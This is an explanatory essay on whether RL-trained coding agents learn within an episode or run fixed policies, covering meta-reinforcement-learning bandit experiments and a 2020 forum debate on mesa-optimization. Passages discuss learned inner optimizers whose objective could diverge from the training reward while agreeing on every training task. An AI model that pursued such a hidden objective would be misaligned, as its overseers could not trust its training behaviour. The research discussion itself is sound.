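# Fixed information-gathering routines and learned in-context adaptation in coding agents

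## What are a routine, a policy and learning in context when the agent writes code?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task in a loop, issuing a command, reading the output and then issuing the next command. Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt many tasks and adjust it to make the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. Agents trained this way often read the code, run the tests and then patch whatever failed. One can describe this behavior as learning that happens inside the trained model, or as an ordinary policy, set during training, that responds to what the agent observes.

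In an invented example, a user of a small Python library reports that the function `load_config()` has crashed since the last release, with an error about a missing "timeout" setting. The agent starts with the report and a copy of the code. It opens `config.py`, which defines the function, and finds code that merges the user's settings with a set of defaults, but sees nothing obviously wrong. It then runs the library's tests. One fails, and the traceback (the chain of function calls that led to the crash) ends in a different file, in a helper function that loses "timeout" when it renames old settings. The agent edits the helper, reruns the tests and submits its patch after they pass. A grading program then runs further tests that the agent never had access to, including one that loads an old settings file and checks the timeout. The patch passes, so the attempt counts as a success.

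This episode fits two descriptions: the agent learned something, or it carried out what it had already learned. It edited a file that it had no particular reason to open at the start, so something it found along the way made a difference. But it may open the obvious file, run the tests and follow the traceback for every bug, in which case nothing about the procedure is new. To choose between the descriptions, or to see that there is no need to choose, we have to know which parts of the system can change while it works.

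### Weights and context

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the scaffold, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request to run a tool, such as a shell command. If it requests a tool, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt begins with the previous one, unchanged, and Codex sends the whole prompt every time so that the server doesn't have to store the conversation between requests.

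The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, therefore stay the same from the first command of the bug fix to the last. Only the context, the text from which the model computes its next step, has grown. Whatever the agent learned about the renaming helper is in that text, so the agent could continue on another machine with the same context, the same weights and an equivalent copy of the repository.

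The context can't grow indefinitely, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a Codex conversation passes a set length, the scaffold replaces the record with a shorter list of items that represents it. Bolin calls this compaction. The model then works from the condensed history, and any detail missing from it can no longer influence the next step unless the agent looks it up again.

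The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* describes the same division as one between an outer algorithm, which edits the trained model, and an inner algorithm, which is the trained model running. In a language model like GPT-3 (2020), the outer algorithm stores information in weights, and the inner one stores it in activations, the temporary values the network computes as it processes its context. The essay acknowledges that GPT-3 could figure out some things this way, but expresses doubt that such a model could keep extending its knowledge indefinitely without the outer algorithm, if only because the context is finite. Compaction loosens that limit but discards detail.

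### How training changes the weights

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier reinforcement learning on language models, in which the model receives one prompt, gives one response and gets one score. In agentic reinforcement learning, the model takes many steps and observes something new after each. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, here from the issue text to the submitted patch, and the reward is the numerical score for that attempt.

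Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, give a full account of one such training run. They began with an open model of 72 billion parameters and 7,249 tasks drawn from real Python repositories. After a round of ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, they repeated the following cycle more than 100 times:

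1. Select a batch of problems, 300 in the first stage of training and 100 in the second.
2. Let the current model attempt each problem ten times.
3. Give an attempt 1 if its final patch passes the validation tests and 0 if it does not, less a penalty for length.
4. Compare each attempt with the other nine on the same problem, and update all the weights so that the steps of better-than-average attempts become more likely and those of worse ones less likely.

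If three of the ten attempts succeed, then, ignoring the length penalty, the average reward is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.46, so each success scores roughly (1 − 0.3)/0.46 = 1.5 and each failure roughly −0.65. If all ten succeed or all ten fail, there is nothing to compare, so the group is not used. The model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, rose from 11% before training to about 20% after the fine-tuning and 39% at the end of training.

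The score applies to the whole attempt, so every token of a successful attempt gets the same 1.5, whether it belongs to a useful test run or a pointless directory listing. Golubev and colleagues name this as a weakness, since it leaves open which actions mattered. The training signal therefore favours neither learning nor routine as such. A rigid sequence of commands and a careful investigation get the same score if they end in equally good patches after equally many steps. Extra steps spent looking around can lower the score, however. In the first stage, the penalty begins after ten steps and grows linearly to a full point at forty, so a correct patch that took 25 steps gets 0.5.

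An all-or-nothing reward at the end is common. *BOAD* (2025), a system that assembles teams of software agents, uses one, and so does *ProgAgent* (2026), which trains models to call tools by writing code. Some projects score attempts differently. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) also covers rewards based on test coverage and execution traces, and Zhang and colleagues allow for partial rewards during an attempt.

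Reinforcement learning is also only one possible origin of the familiar order of steps. Golubev and colleagues began every episode with instructions that included advice to explore the repository, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the source and rerun the script. An agent that takes these steps in order may be following that prompt.

### The hidden part of the problem

The agent in the invented case did not know at the start which piece of code was at fault. This is an example of a hidden instance variable, written z, which is a fact that differs between task instances, affects which action is right, and is not given at the start. Tasks come from some distribution, so each episode begins with a draw of z from p(z), and the agent does not see the value drawn.

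The agent sees the history h, which consists of the issue text, its own first command, the output, its second command and so on up to the present. Its policy, written π(a given h), is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible action given the history. This rule is fixed once training ends, though the behaviour it produces can vary widely. The belief, p(z given h), is the probability of each possible value of z given the history. An observer could calculate it from the history and the task distribution, but the model may or may not contain anything that corresponds to it.

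This set-up is called a partially observable Markov decision process. Golubev and colleagues define their task this way, with the full contents of the machine (files, source code, running processes) as the hidden state and command output as the observations, and *ProgAgent* uses the same formulation. Most of that state changes as the agent works. The variable z is the part that stays fixed for the whole episode, which here is what was wrong with the code when the agent started.

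Some numbers show what the history is worth. Suppose that bugs with this sort of report come from the loading function in 60% of cases and from the renaming helper in 40%, and that a patch succeeds only if it goes to the right place. An agent that patches without looking should choose the loading function, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Now let it run the tests first. If the loading function is at fault, the traceback ends there with probability 0.9. If the helper is at fault, the traceback still ends in the loading function with probability 0.2 and in the helper otherwise. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the observation and rescales:

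p(helper given traceback in helper) = (0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) ≈ 0.84

If the traceback ends in the helper, the agent should patch the helper, even though the bug was initially less likely to be there. If the traceback ends in the loading function, the probability that the bug is there rises to about 0.87, and the agent should patch that function. An agent that follows the traceback succeeds in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 86% of cases, while a policy that ignores the test output succeeds in at most 60%.

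The best policy in a partially observable problem depends on the history because the right action depends on z and the history carries information about z. A policy that discards this information loses reward whenever the information would have changed its choice. If the agent could see the full state at every step, it would not need the history. In *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) work out the theory for models with a memory that train on tasks with a hidden parameter. Under ideal conditions, a model that minimises its average loss over such tasks comes to behave as if it updated a belief by Bayes' rule, and it does this in its memory, without changing its weights. The memory need not keep everything. For example, to predict the tosses of a coin of unknown bias, it needs only the counts of heads and tails, because their order doesn't affect the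 prediction.

An agent can do worse if it ignores what it has already tried. In an experiment in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021), an agent guessed what item of clothing a picture showed, and each wrong guess brought a penalty and another try at the same picture. A standard algorithm, which treats the picture as the whole state, produced an agent that repeated the same wrong answer for the rest of the episode. An agent that worked down its list of candidates did just as well on the training pictures and better on new ones. Its weights did not change between its first and second guesses, but it took into account that the first had failed.

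*BOAD* models the coding problem as an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent acts on a known state, rather than as a partially observable one. The choice of model makes little difference, and we can't tell from it whether an agent learns, because a partially observable problem becomes an ordinary one if the state is defined as the agent's history or belief.

### Choosing what to look at and using what was seen

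People call an agent "adaptive" when what it finds changes either how it gathers further information or what patch it writes. In the worked example, only the patch changes. The agent always runs the tests first, whatever the issue text, and then patches immediately. This is a fixed routine, because training set the information-gathering steps and their order, and they do not depend on what the agent finds. The whole gain from 60% to 86% comes from adapting the patch to the test results.

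The other kind of adaptation is in what the agent chooses to inspect. Suppose the helper reads its list of old names from a separate table, which may also be at fault. Opening the table is worth a step if the traceback ends in the helper, but probably a waste if it ends in the loading function. An agent that opens the table only in the first case is using what it has already found to choose what to look at next. Zhang and colleagues make a related distinction between actions that acquire information and actions that modify the environment, though in coding one command can easily do both, such as a script that applies a fix and reruns the failing test.

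Whether an agent adapts its search is separate from whether its final action depends on what it finds. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo by looking through the windows of the enclosures. It could follow a fixed routine, checking the windows in the same order in every zoo, and still enter a different enclosure each time. Conversely, a coding agent might follow up each clue with a well-chosen search and then submit the patch it would have written after reading only the issue. Its command log would look responsive even though the search had no effect on the patch.

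So an agent with a fixed routine can still adapt in context, if that means changing its behaviour within an episode because of what it observed, while its weights stay frozen. Calling an agent a policy does not rule out learning either. Any agent with frozen weights is an observation-conditioned policy, a fixed rule from histories to actions, even one that could master an unfamiliar programming language from its manual during an episode. We need further criteria to decide whether all such adaptation counts as learning, or only the more demanding kinds.

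*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a mesa-optimizer as a trained model that itself searches over options according to an objective represented inside it. Agentic training rewards success on long tasks with many unknowns, where a model that searched through possible plans might do well, so people ask whether it produces mesa-optimizers. The answer matters for safety because a mesa-optimizer's objective could differ from the reward even if the two agreed on every training task.

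## Is adapting within an episode learning, or only responding to observations?

In August 2020, members of an online AI alignment research forum argued over whether reinforcement learning had already produced a mesa-optimizer. They were discussing small neural networks that chose between simulated slot machines. Adam Scholl thought the networks were a clear case of mesa-optimization because they kept getting better at a new task after their weights had stopped changing. Rohin Shah replied that any good policy for such a task has to depend on what the agent has seen, so the result was to be expected. The same question arises for coding agents, but their setting is messier than slot machines, where one can often work out the best possible behaviour and compare it with what the network did.

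### Networks that improve with frozen weights

Two groups published the basic experiments in November 2016. Both used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and passes activations from each step to the next. These activations serve as its memory, roughly as the growing context does for a language model.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained such a network on bandit problems. Here, each arm of a slot machine pays out with its own unknown probability, and the player tries to collect as much as possible in a fixed number of pulls. The simplest version had two arms. At the start of each episode, the computer drew a payoff probability for each arm, uniformly between 0 and 1, and kept both for 100 pulls. This pair of probabilities is the hidden instance variable. Before each pull, the network received its last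 action, the resulting reward and the number of the pull. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights over 20,000 episodes to increase the total reward.

The researchers then set the learning rate to zero and gave the network 300 new episodes. They measured regret, which is the expected reward a player loses by pulling the worse arm. The network had less regret than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard methods for such problems, but more than Gittins indices, the benchmark for optimal play. These results average the best five of 100 training configurations, so a typical run would look worse. Without the reward input, the network did no better than chance, because rewards were its only information about which arm was better.

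In another version there were eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1, and the good arm changed from episode to episode. The eleventh arm gave between 0.1 and 1, and its reward identified the good arm, so 0.2 meant arm two. The trained network always pulled the eleventh arm first and then the good arm four times, for an average total reward of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. Trying the first ten arms one by one until the 5 turns up averages 11. Like a coding agent that always runs the tests first, the network followed a fixed routine and adapted only what it did afterwards. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present this as a learned reinforcement learning procedure.

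In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave their network similar inputs: the current state, the last action and reward, and a flag marking the end of an attempt. The network kept its memory across attempts at the same problem, losing it only when a new problem began, and was trained to maximize the total reward over all the attempts. On bandit problems with five arms and 100 pulls, it collected an average total reward of 78.7, about the same as the Gittins method (78.3) and far more than random play (49.9). With 50 arms and 500 pulls, it collected 438.9, less than the Gittins method's 463.7.

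The same method also worked in small mazes that the network saw only as images. In the best training run, the network needed an average of about 52 steps to find the target on its first successful attempt and 39 on its second, in the same maze with the target in the same place. The average did not improve further, and by the fifth attempt it had risen to about 44 steps. Sometimes the network seemed not to retain the target's location and started exploring again.

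Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, proposed that the brain works this way too. In their theory, dopamine slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, as the training algorithm adjusts a network's weights, and the cortex then learns quickly through its own activity. In one simulation, a network chose between two arms whose payoff probabilities alternated between stable and volatile periods. With its weights frozen, the network relied more on recent results in the volatile periods, as people do. The learning rate that describes its choices, meaning the amount by which each new result shifts the estimate of an arm's value, was orders of magnitude larger than the 0.00005 that the training algorithm had used to adjust its weights.

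That difference is one reason the researchers say the network contains a second reinforcement learning algorithm. They call the effect meta-reinforcement learning, which here means reinforcement learning over many related tasks that rewards a policy for adapting to each one.

### Was the result news?

Scholl's post was a set of notes on this 2018 paper and on an interview with its senior author, Matthew Botvinick. Botvinick said the group had used reinforcement learning to train a network with a memory on a series of similar tasks, and a second learning algorithm had appeared, which they had not set out to build. Scholl thought this looked like what the literature on mesa-optimization had warned about, where an outer optimization process unintentionally produces an inner one. One commenter wrote that learning with frozen weights suggested mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid, but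 became less sure after reading Shah.

Shah's argument starts from partial observability. The better arm is hidden, like the faulty code in the bug example, so the best policy has to depend on the history. If training works at all, it will therefore produce a network that tries the arms and then settles on one. Shah considers it normal for a policy to depend on its observations, and thinks the result sounded remarkable mainly because researchers have long studied bandit problems and call the solutions "learning algorithms".

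Shah thought it reasonable to describe the system both as conditioning on observations and as giving rise to a separate learning algorithm, and he agreed that the learning took place in the activations, not the weights. He objected to readers changing their minds a good deal because of a result that basic theory already predicted.

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gives a 30% probability to the claim that reinforcement learning tends to produce mesa-optimizers, and expects to see frozen-weight adaptation in 99% of cases if the claim is true. If the reader would expect it in 95% of cases even if the claim were false, seeing it in the experiment raises the claim's probability to only about 31%. If the reader would expect it in only 30% of cases if the claim were false, the probability rises to about 59%. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how often one should expect this adaptation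 if the claim is false.

Scholl asked why, in that case, the researchers had been surprised, since several of them had published in machine learning. He added that Duan and colleagues, who clearly knew the field, described their result in much the same way. Shah was also puzzled by the surprise, and he granted that it counted against his claim that reinforcement learning researchers would find the result obvious. But he said the *RL^2* paper reads as an account of how to make an approach work and does not claim a surprising discovery.

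The papers themselves mostly support Shah. Duan and colleagues write that their objective forces the agent to act on its belief about which problem it faces. They call the set-up a partially observable Markov decision process and trace the idea to control theory from 1960. Wang and colleagues cite work on learning in fixed-weight networks that goes back to 1990. Those networks received the right answers as training targets, and Wang and colleagues extended the idea to learning from rewards.

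The theory describes only the best policy, so whether training would find it was an open question. The results were uneven. In the maze experiments, performance varied greatly with the network's random starting weights. On the problem with 50 arms, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method directly, and it matched that method. The network could therefore represent the better strategy, but reinforcement learning had failed to find it. The experiments do show that a generic training algorithm can sometimes find such policies, but this is a finding about how well training works and doesn't tell us whether the trained network searches or has an objective.

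### A rule of thumb or a Bayesian estimate?

Another participant, Nevan Wichers, doubted that these networks contained an optimizer, because a very simple heuristic might be enough. His example was a rule that, nine times out of ten, picks the image that brought the highest reward in the last ten steps, and otherwise picks at random. Such a policy does not consider and evaluate possible actions. Wichers also didn't think it was special that the network received its last reward as an input, since that reward is just another observation.

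The writer Gwern answered that researchers in this field usually claim these networks do more than follow a play-the-winner rule, which is not optimal and which a single neuron could carry out. They say the network's activity tracks the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution, which summarize the history while keeping everything relevant to the decision. Here, as with the coin of unknown bias, those statistics are the counts of wins and losses.

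Suppose one arm has produced eight wins and then a loss, and the player has never tried the other. A win-stay, lose-shift rule, the simplest form of playing the winner, looks only at the last result and switches. An agent that keeps counts estimates each payoff instead. With a uniform prior, the estimate is (wins + 1) / (pulls + 2), so the first arm gets

(8 + 1) / (9 + 2) = 9/11 ≈ 0.82

and the untried arm gets 1/2. An agent that compares the two estimates stays where it is. (The best policy also allows for what it could find out by trying the other arm, so it does not always choose the higher estimate.)

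Ortega and colleagues explain how a network can arrive at 9/11 without applying Bayes' rule. During training, the computer draws a payoff probability for each arm and then generates wins and losses from it. Many different arms will happen to start with eight wins and a loss. Most of them have high payoff probabilities, because such arms produce this record more often, and the mix of probabilities among them is exactly what Bayes' rule would assign. On average, these arms win on the next pull 9 times out of 11. A network trained to predict the next result as well as possible therefore learns to output 9/11 after this history, because that is the average of what it has seen. Ortega and colleagues say that the network amortizes the inference, meaning that the difficult computation happens once, during training, and the running network only has to update its memory and output the answer. Gwern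 quoted a similar comparison from Duff (2002), who likened the process to compiling a learning strategy in advance and loading it into the agent.

This helps explain why Shah could accept both descriptions. The trained network may contain only a fixed mapping from counts to estimates, and in that sense it just responds to observations. But the mapping gives the estimates a Bayesian learner would give, and those estimates improve with evidence.

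The result assumes that the true task is among those that training covers, and we can expect the network to match the Bayesian answer only on histories that are reasonably common in training. It also concerns what the network computes from its inputs, so by itself it can't show that Gwern was right about any particular network. That requires experiments, and some of them distinguish a crude heuristic from a Bayesian estimate much better than others.

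When two arms give rewards with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, a win-stay, lose-shift player chooses the worse arm a quarter of the time in the long run, because it leaves the better arm after every loss. Over 100 pulls, it loses about 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 in expected reward. Wang and colleagues (2018) plot their network's loss on this problem on a scale that ends at about 4, so the network can't have been following that rule. Wichers's own rule is harder to exclude this way because it uses the last ten steps. Its random choices alone lose about 2.5, and the rest of its loss depends on how often it misidentifies the better arm.

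The simulation with stable and volatile periods is a better test of his suggestion. A rule with a fixed ten-step memory gives recent results the same weight in both periods, while the network changed how much weight it gave them. The 2018 paper also reports that about 37% of the network's units tracked how volatile the payoffs currently were. In another task, units carried information about the last action, the last reward and the current value of the choice. These findings are roughly what Gwern's account predicts, though a unit can correlate with a quantity that the network does not use.

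The experiment most like Wichers's example can't settle the question. It is modelled on work by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who in 1949 gave monkeys repeated choices between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. Practised monkeys needed a single trial to find out which. In the 2016 version, the network chose between two images it had never seen in training, and from the second trial on it always selected the rewarded one. This is an impressive feat of memory for unfamiliar images. But one image is always rewarded and the other never is, so the best possible policy after the first trial is to repeat a rewarded choice and otherwise switch. A Bayesian learner would therefore behave identically to a win-stay, lose-shift rule.

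A Bayes-optimal policy can be simple. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of arms where one wins with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the only unknown is which is which. Each win on the first arm, or loss on the second, multiplies the odds that the first is better by 3, and each opposite result divides them by 3. Eight wins and a loss on the first arm leave the odds at 3^7, or 2,187 to 1. The agent can do this Bayesian inference with one running total, which a single neuron could keep, and it should pull whichever arm is more likely to be better.

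### Finding the task or learning it

Vaniver, another participant, avoided some of this trouble by distinguishing task location from task learning. Task location means recognising which of many already mastered tasks one is facing. Task learning means acquiring, during the episode, an ability or rule that training did not supply. The problem just described is plainly task location, because the network has practised both orders of the arms thousands of times and only has to find out which one it has been given. When payoffs are drawn from the whole range between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible machines, but they all belong to one family that the network has practised on throughout training. A coding agent is also locating a task when it works out which of the usual causes is behind a bug. It would be learning a task if it mastered an unfamiliar programming language from the manual.

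One can look for the difference by testing a network on tasks outside its training distribution, as Wang and colleagues did in 2016. Some of their networks had trained only on linked arms, whose payoff probabilities always add up to 1. For such a network, one win and eight losses on the first arm imply that the second should pay with probability 9/11. If the arms are in fact independent, those nine pulls provide no information about the second arm, and the estimate should still be 1/2. Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent ones. They had 100 pulls in which to detect that the arms were no longer linked, but checking for this had never been useful during training.

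The networks did better on other tests. Those trained on only two settings of the linked arms, such as 0.75 and 0.25 in either order, also did well when the payoffs could take any value. Training on these settings also prepared a network for a harder problem, with payoffs of 0.6 and 0.4, about as well as training on the harder problem itself. Duan and colleagues found that a network trained in small mazes still took a shorter path on its second attempt in larger ones, averaging 152 steps against 180 on its first. So these networks did more than recognise the exact tasks they had practised. But in each successful case, the rule that linked the tasks was the same as in training, with the arms still linked or the target staying in place. When Wang and colleagues removed the rule, the networks did worse. This looks more like task location over a broad family than like task learning.

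Harlow's task is a mixed case. The images were new to the network, so it had to pick up during the episode which one was rewarded. It could already have stored the rule that the same one of the two images is rewarded every time. Wang and colleagues describe a new image as being bound to a role in the task, and that role came from training. One can say that the network learned a fact during the episode, but it did not learn a new way of using facts.

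### What the behaviour leaves open

Evan Hubinger, first author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, had reached much the same view before Shah commented. He thought that nothing in the post was new, and that the result was no evidence about the models' internal structure and therefore not really evidence about mesa-optimization. His point follows because a mesa-optimizer is defined by how it works inside, and models that work quite differently inside can behave the same way.

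One of the 2016 experiments shows the problem. Wang and colleagues used a version of the two-step task, which neuroscientists use to tell planning from habit. Each round starts with a choice between two actions. The first leads to room A with probability 0.75 and otherwise to room B, and the second has the reverse odds. In each episode, one room gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the network has to find out which room is better.

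Suppose the network takes the second action, lands in room A although that was unlikely, and gets a reward. A learner that simply strengthens whatever action came before a reward will repeat the second action, while a planner that considers where the actions lead will switch to the first, because it is more likely to lead back to room A. The network switched, which the field usually counts as model-based behaviour, meaning that the agent uses an internal model of the task to choose its actions. The algorithm that trained the network, however, was model-free.

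But a system could also switch without planning. The reward in room A raises the probability that A is the good room from 0.5 to 0.9. The first action is then rewarded with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the second with probability 0.34. A planner might calculate these probabilities before each choice. A network could make the same choices by keeping track of which room seems to be the good one and looking up the action in a table with two entries, the first action for A and the second for B. Wang and colleagues noted that a model-free system with a suitable representation of the state can produce the same pattern, and they suspected that their network worked this way.

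In 2018 they also examined how choices depended on several earlier rounds. They report that in rats the resulting pattern rules out one model-free alternative, and they found model-based behaviour in their network by the same analysis. In one trained network, the errors in predicted reward also matched those of a model-based algorithm closely (r² = 0.89) and those of a model-free one hardly at all. These results exclude the simplest kind of habit, but they may not exclude the two-entry table, since a network that tracked the rewarded room and looked up the action should make similar prediction errors.

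Later work on these networks uses both descriptions that Shah accepted. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that *RL^2* training aims to produce a history-dependent policy. It also says that if training reaches its optimum, the result is a free-standing reinforcement learning algorithm that mimics the Bayes-optimal policy. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one can still separate inner and outer learning stages in theory, although a single network represents the policy.

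Scholl and Shah disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accepted that the networks improved within an episode while their weights stayed frozen, that the improvement lay in the activations, and that this can be called a learning algorithm. Both could also expect more capable systems to do more of this. Shah remarked that anything generally intelligent must be able to learn quickly, so if quick learning is enough to make a system a mesa-optimizer, a generally intelligent agent trained by reinforcement learning is one by definition, and no bandit experiment could be evidence for or against that.

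## When does a memorized procedure count as learning?

An agent's behaviour on its training tasks can't show whether it learns, because a lookup table could produce the same behaviour. If an agent works for ten steps and each command returns one of four outputs that matter (the tests pass, they fail in the file the agent last edited, they fail somewhere else, or they don't run at all), there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible sequences of outputs. In principle, someone could list the best next action after every full or partial sequence in a table of 1,398,101 rows. An agent that only looked up its row would do exactly as well as an ideal Bayesian debugger, since it would issue the same command after every sequence.

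A table can represent any adaptive policy with finitely many histories, so the possibility of writing one is no evidence about a particular agent. The table's size is more informative. With thirty steps instead of ten, there are about 10^18 sequences, or 16 million for every weight in the 72-billion-parameter model that Golubev and colleagues trained. Training couldn't fill such a table either. A hundred cycles with 300 problems and ten attempts at each make 300,000 attempts, less than a third of the number of sequences even in the ten-step case. An agent that still does well must treat many histories alike, including some it never encountered in training.

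This rules out a literal table, but the agent may be using a short rule instead. The essay *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* gives tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that simple rules solve perfectly. Similarly, the rule "open the file where the tests failed" covers an enormous number of histories. We therefore need to ask what kind of rule the agent has, and what the agent does in situations unlike anything in training.

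### From a script to a new skill

There are several steps between a script and an agent that acquires a new skill:

1. Fixed command sequence. The agent reinstalls the project's dependencies, runs the code formatter and submits the result, whatever the output. Occasionally this fixes a bug.
2. Fixed gathering, with a patch that depends on the findings. The agent always runs the tests first and then edits the function where the traceback ends.
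3. Branching procedure. The agent runs the tests, then opens the table of old setting names if the traceback ends in the renaming helper, or the list of defaults if it ends in the loading function.
4. Task location. The crashes began with the last release, only old settings files cause them, and the documentation spells the missing setting differently. Together these clues suggest a botched renaming. The agent repaired many of those in training, and it switches to the approach that worked there.
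5. Task learning. The project keeps its settings in a small language that its own developers invented. The agent works out the grammar from existing files and a few failed attempts, and then writes a correct new file.

Researchers begin to use the word "learning" at different points in this series. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) set a very low threshold. They compare the best policy that can use all earlier observations with the best one that has only the current observation and the time. If access to the past improves performance, they expect training to produce some kind of in-context learning. They give the second policy the time because a fixed sequence of outputs requires nothing else. The agent that runs the formatter therefore doesn't qualify, but a model that has to repeat information it received at the first step does.

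By this measure, an agent that patches where the traceback ends may not have to learn anything, because the traceback is its current observation. Shah compared the bandit networks to a network that plays Pong by looking at where the ball is. The comparison fits this agent better than it fits the bandit networks, whose useful observations are in the past. But the coding agent also needs past observations if the decisive clue was in a file it read before the test run, or if it has to avoid a fix it already tried.

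Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, define a learning algorithm as one whose predictions improve as it receives more examples. They call improvement only on tasks very similar to the training tasks task identification, which is another term for task location. A general-purpose learner must also improve on significantly different tasks. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that, under mild assumptions, a model pretrained on a mixture of many hidden tasks can pick up these tasks efficiently from examples in its prompt. They too describe this as more a matter of identifying the task than of learning it. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning does count as learning mathematically, but that fully characterising it requires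 experiments.

"Inner learning" has at least two senses. In the weak sense, it is any improvement within an episode while the weights stay frozen. In the strong sense, it is a general updating procedure that also works on structure the model did not get from training.

### One rule, many commands

An agent's place in the series also depends on how we describe its behaviour. Suppose it opens `helpers.py` after the tests fail in one repository and `models.py` after they fail in another. The agent adapts to each project if we compare the commands, but it follows one fixed rule everywhere if we describe its behaviour as "open the file named in the traceback".

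Both descriptions are correct, and there are more general and more specific ones. Almost every coding agent follows a fixed routine if the routine is described as "read, test, edit", but hardly any does if every character of every command has to match. Even a textbook learning procedure is a fixed rule when described generally enough. In a bandit problem, the rule "estimate each arm's payoff from its wins and losses, and allow for what another pull might reveal" is the same in every episode, and so is Bayes' rule.

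We therefore have to specify which steps count as the same before we can call something a fixed routine. We can count two steps as the same if one instruction covers both, names no particular repository and contains no "if". By this convention, an agent follows a fixed routine if it always opens the file named in the traceback, but not if it opens that file after some errors and the project's change history after others.

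Even whether the weights stay fixed depends on how one describes the computation. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) studies the transformer block, the repeating unit of most language models. It shows that running a block with a context is mathematically equivalent to running it without the context but with slightly different weights in one of its layers. The stored weights don't change, but one can describe the same computation either as a fixed model that reads its context or as a context that modifies the model.

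One participant in the 2020 discussion suggested dropping the word "learning" there because it covered too many things, and instead describing how sophisticated a policy's responses are. This would end some arguments, but we would still want to know what the agent can do in an unfamiliar project.

### Learning inside a fixed routine

An agent can follow a fixed routine when it gathers information and still learn something from what it gathers. The table separates the two:

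| | Training settled how the agent uses its findings | The agent works out during the episode how to use them |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed gathering** | Runs the tests and edits the function where the traceback ends | Always reads the same files, infers an unfamiliar convention from them and writes a patch that follows it |
| **Adaptive gathering** | Follows the calls from file to file until it finds where the setting disappears, then applies a standard repair | Tries small inputs in an undocumented settings language, chooses each one to settle a remaining doubt, then writes the patch in that language |

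Suppose a coding agent starts every bug fix by reading the module named in the issue, then its helper file, then the tests. In one project, functions whose names end in `_k` measure time in ticks, but this convention is undocumented. One test checks that `wait_k(40)` waits for one second, and another checks that `pause_k(120)` waits for three. The agent concludes that a second has 40 ticks and enters a 30-second timeout as 1,200. Another agent runs the same commands up to the patch but writes 30 out of habit, which gives a timeout of three quarters of a second.

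The first agent has converted units many times in training and only had to find the number 40, so the example is far from the strong sense of inner learning. But the reading order doesn't limit the agent to such simple cases, because the same three files could contain an entire invented language.

Conversely, an agent can search adaptively without learning how to do anything new. For example, it might follow a long chain of calls through an unfamiliar codebase to discover where to apply a repair it has used many times before. Lampinen and colleagues similarly treat what a model learns, how it learns it and how it applies it as separate questions.

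### Is the difference only one of degree?

Abram Demski, another participant in the 2020 discussion, used the weather to show how a good predictor can gradually become something like a learner. In his first example, it is usually sunny, and rainy days always come in pairs. A trained model will predict a second rainy day after the first, and Demski sees no inner learning in this. He then changes the example so that rainy spells last longer and rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely. After a single rainy day, the model gets better at predicting the wet spell, which looks a little like learning from one example. If each further rainy day makes the next even more likely, a model with frozen weights keeps improving as long as the rain lasts.

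Finally, the weather patterns themselves change over time. Sun and rain may alternate for a while, then long spells may become more likely to end, and then a cycle such as rain, rain, sun may repeat. A model that predicts all of this has to adapt to so many situations that it starts to resemble a general learning procedure, but it may contain only a good estimate of tomorrow's weather given the days before. Demski adds that, with enough variety, training may more easily produce a general way of adapting than cover all the special cases.

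The intermediate stages are hard to classify because different methods can produce the same forecasts. If each season has its own chance of rain, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the formula for the slot machines applies. When it has rained every day so far, the probability of rain tomorrow is 2/3 after one day, 3/4 after two and 10/11 after nine. A model could store these fractions as a list or calculate them from a count.

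Demski leaned towards thinking there was a meaningful distinction between a general-purpose learning algorithm and a very good conditional model, although he found the boundary very fuzzy. Shah leaned towards seeing a continuous spectrum, where the difference is more like that between warm and hot water than between water and ice. He pointed out that human reasoning could formally count as a very good conditional model.

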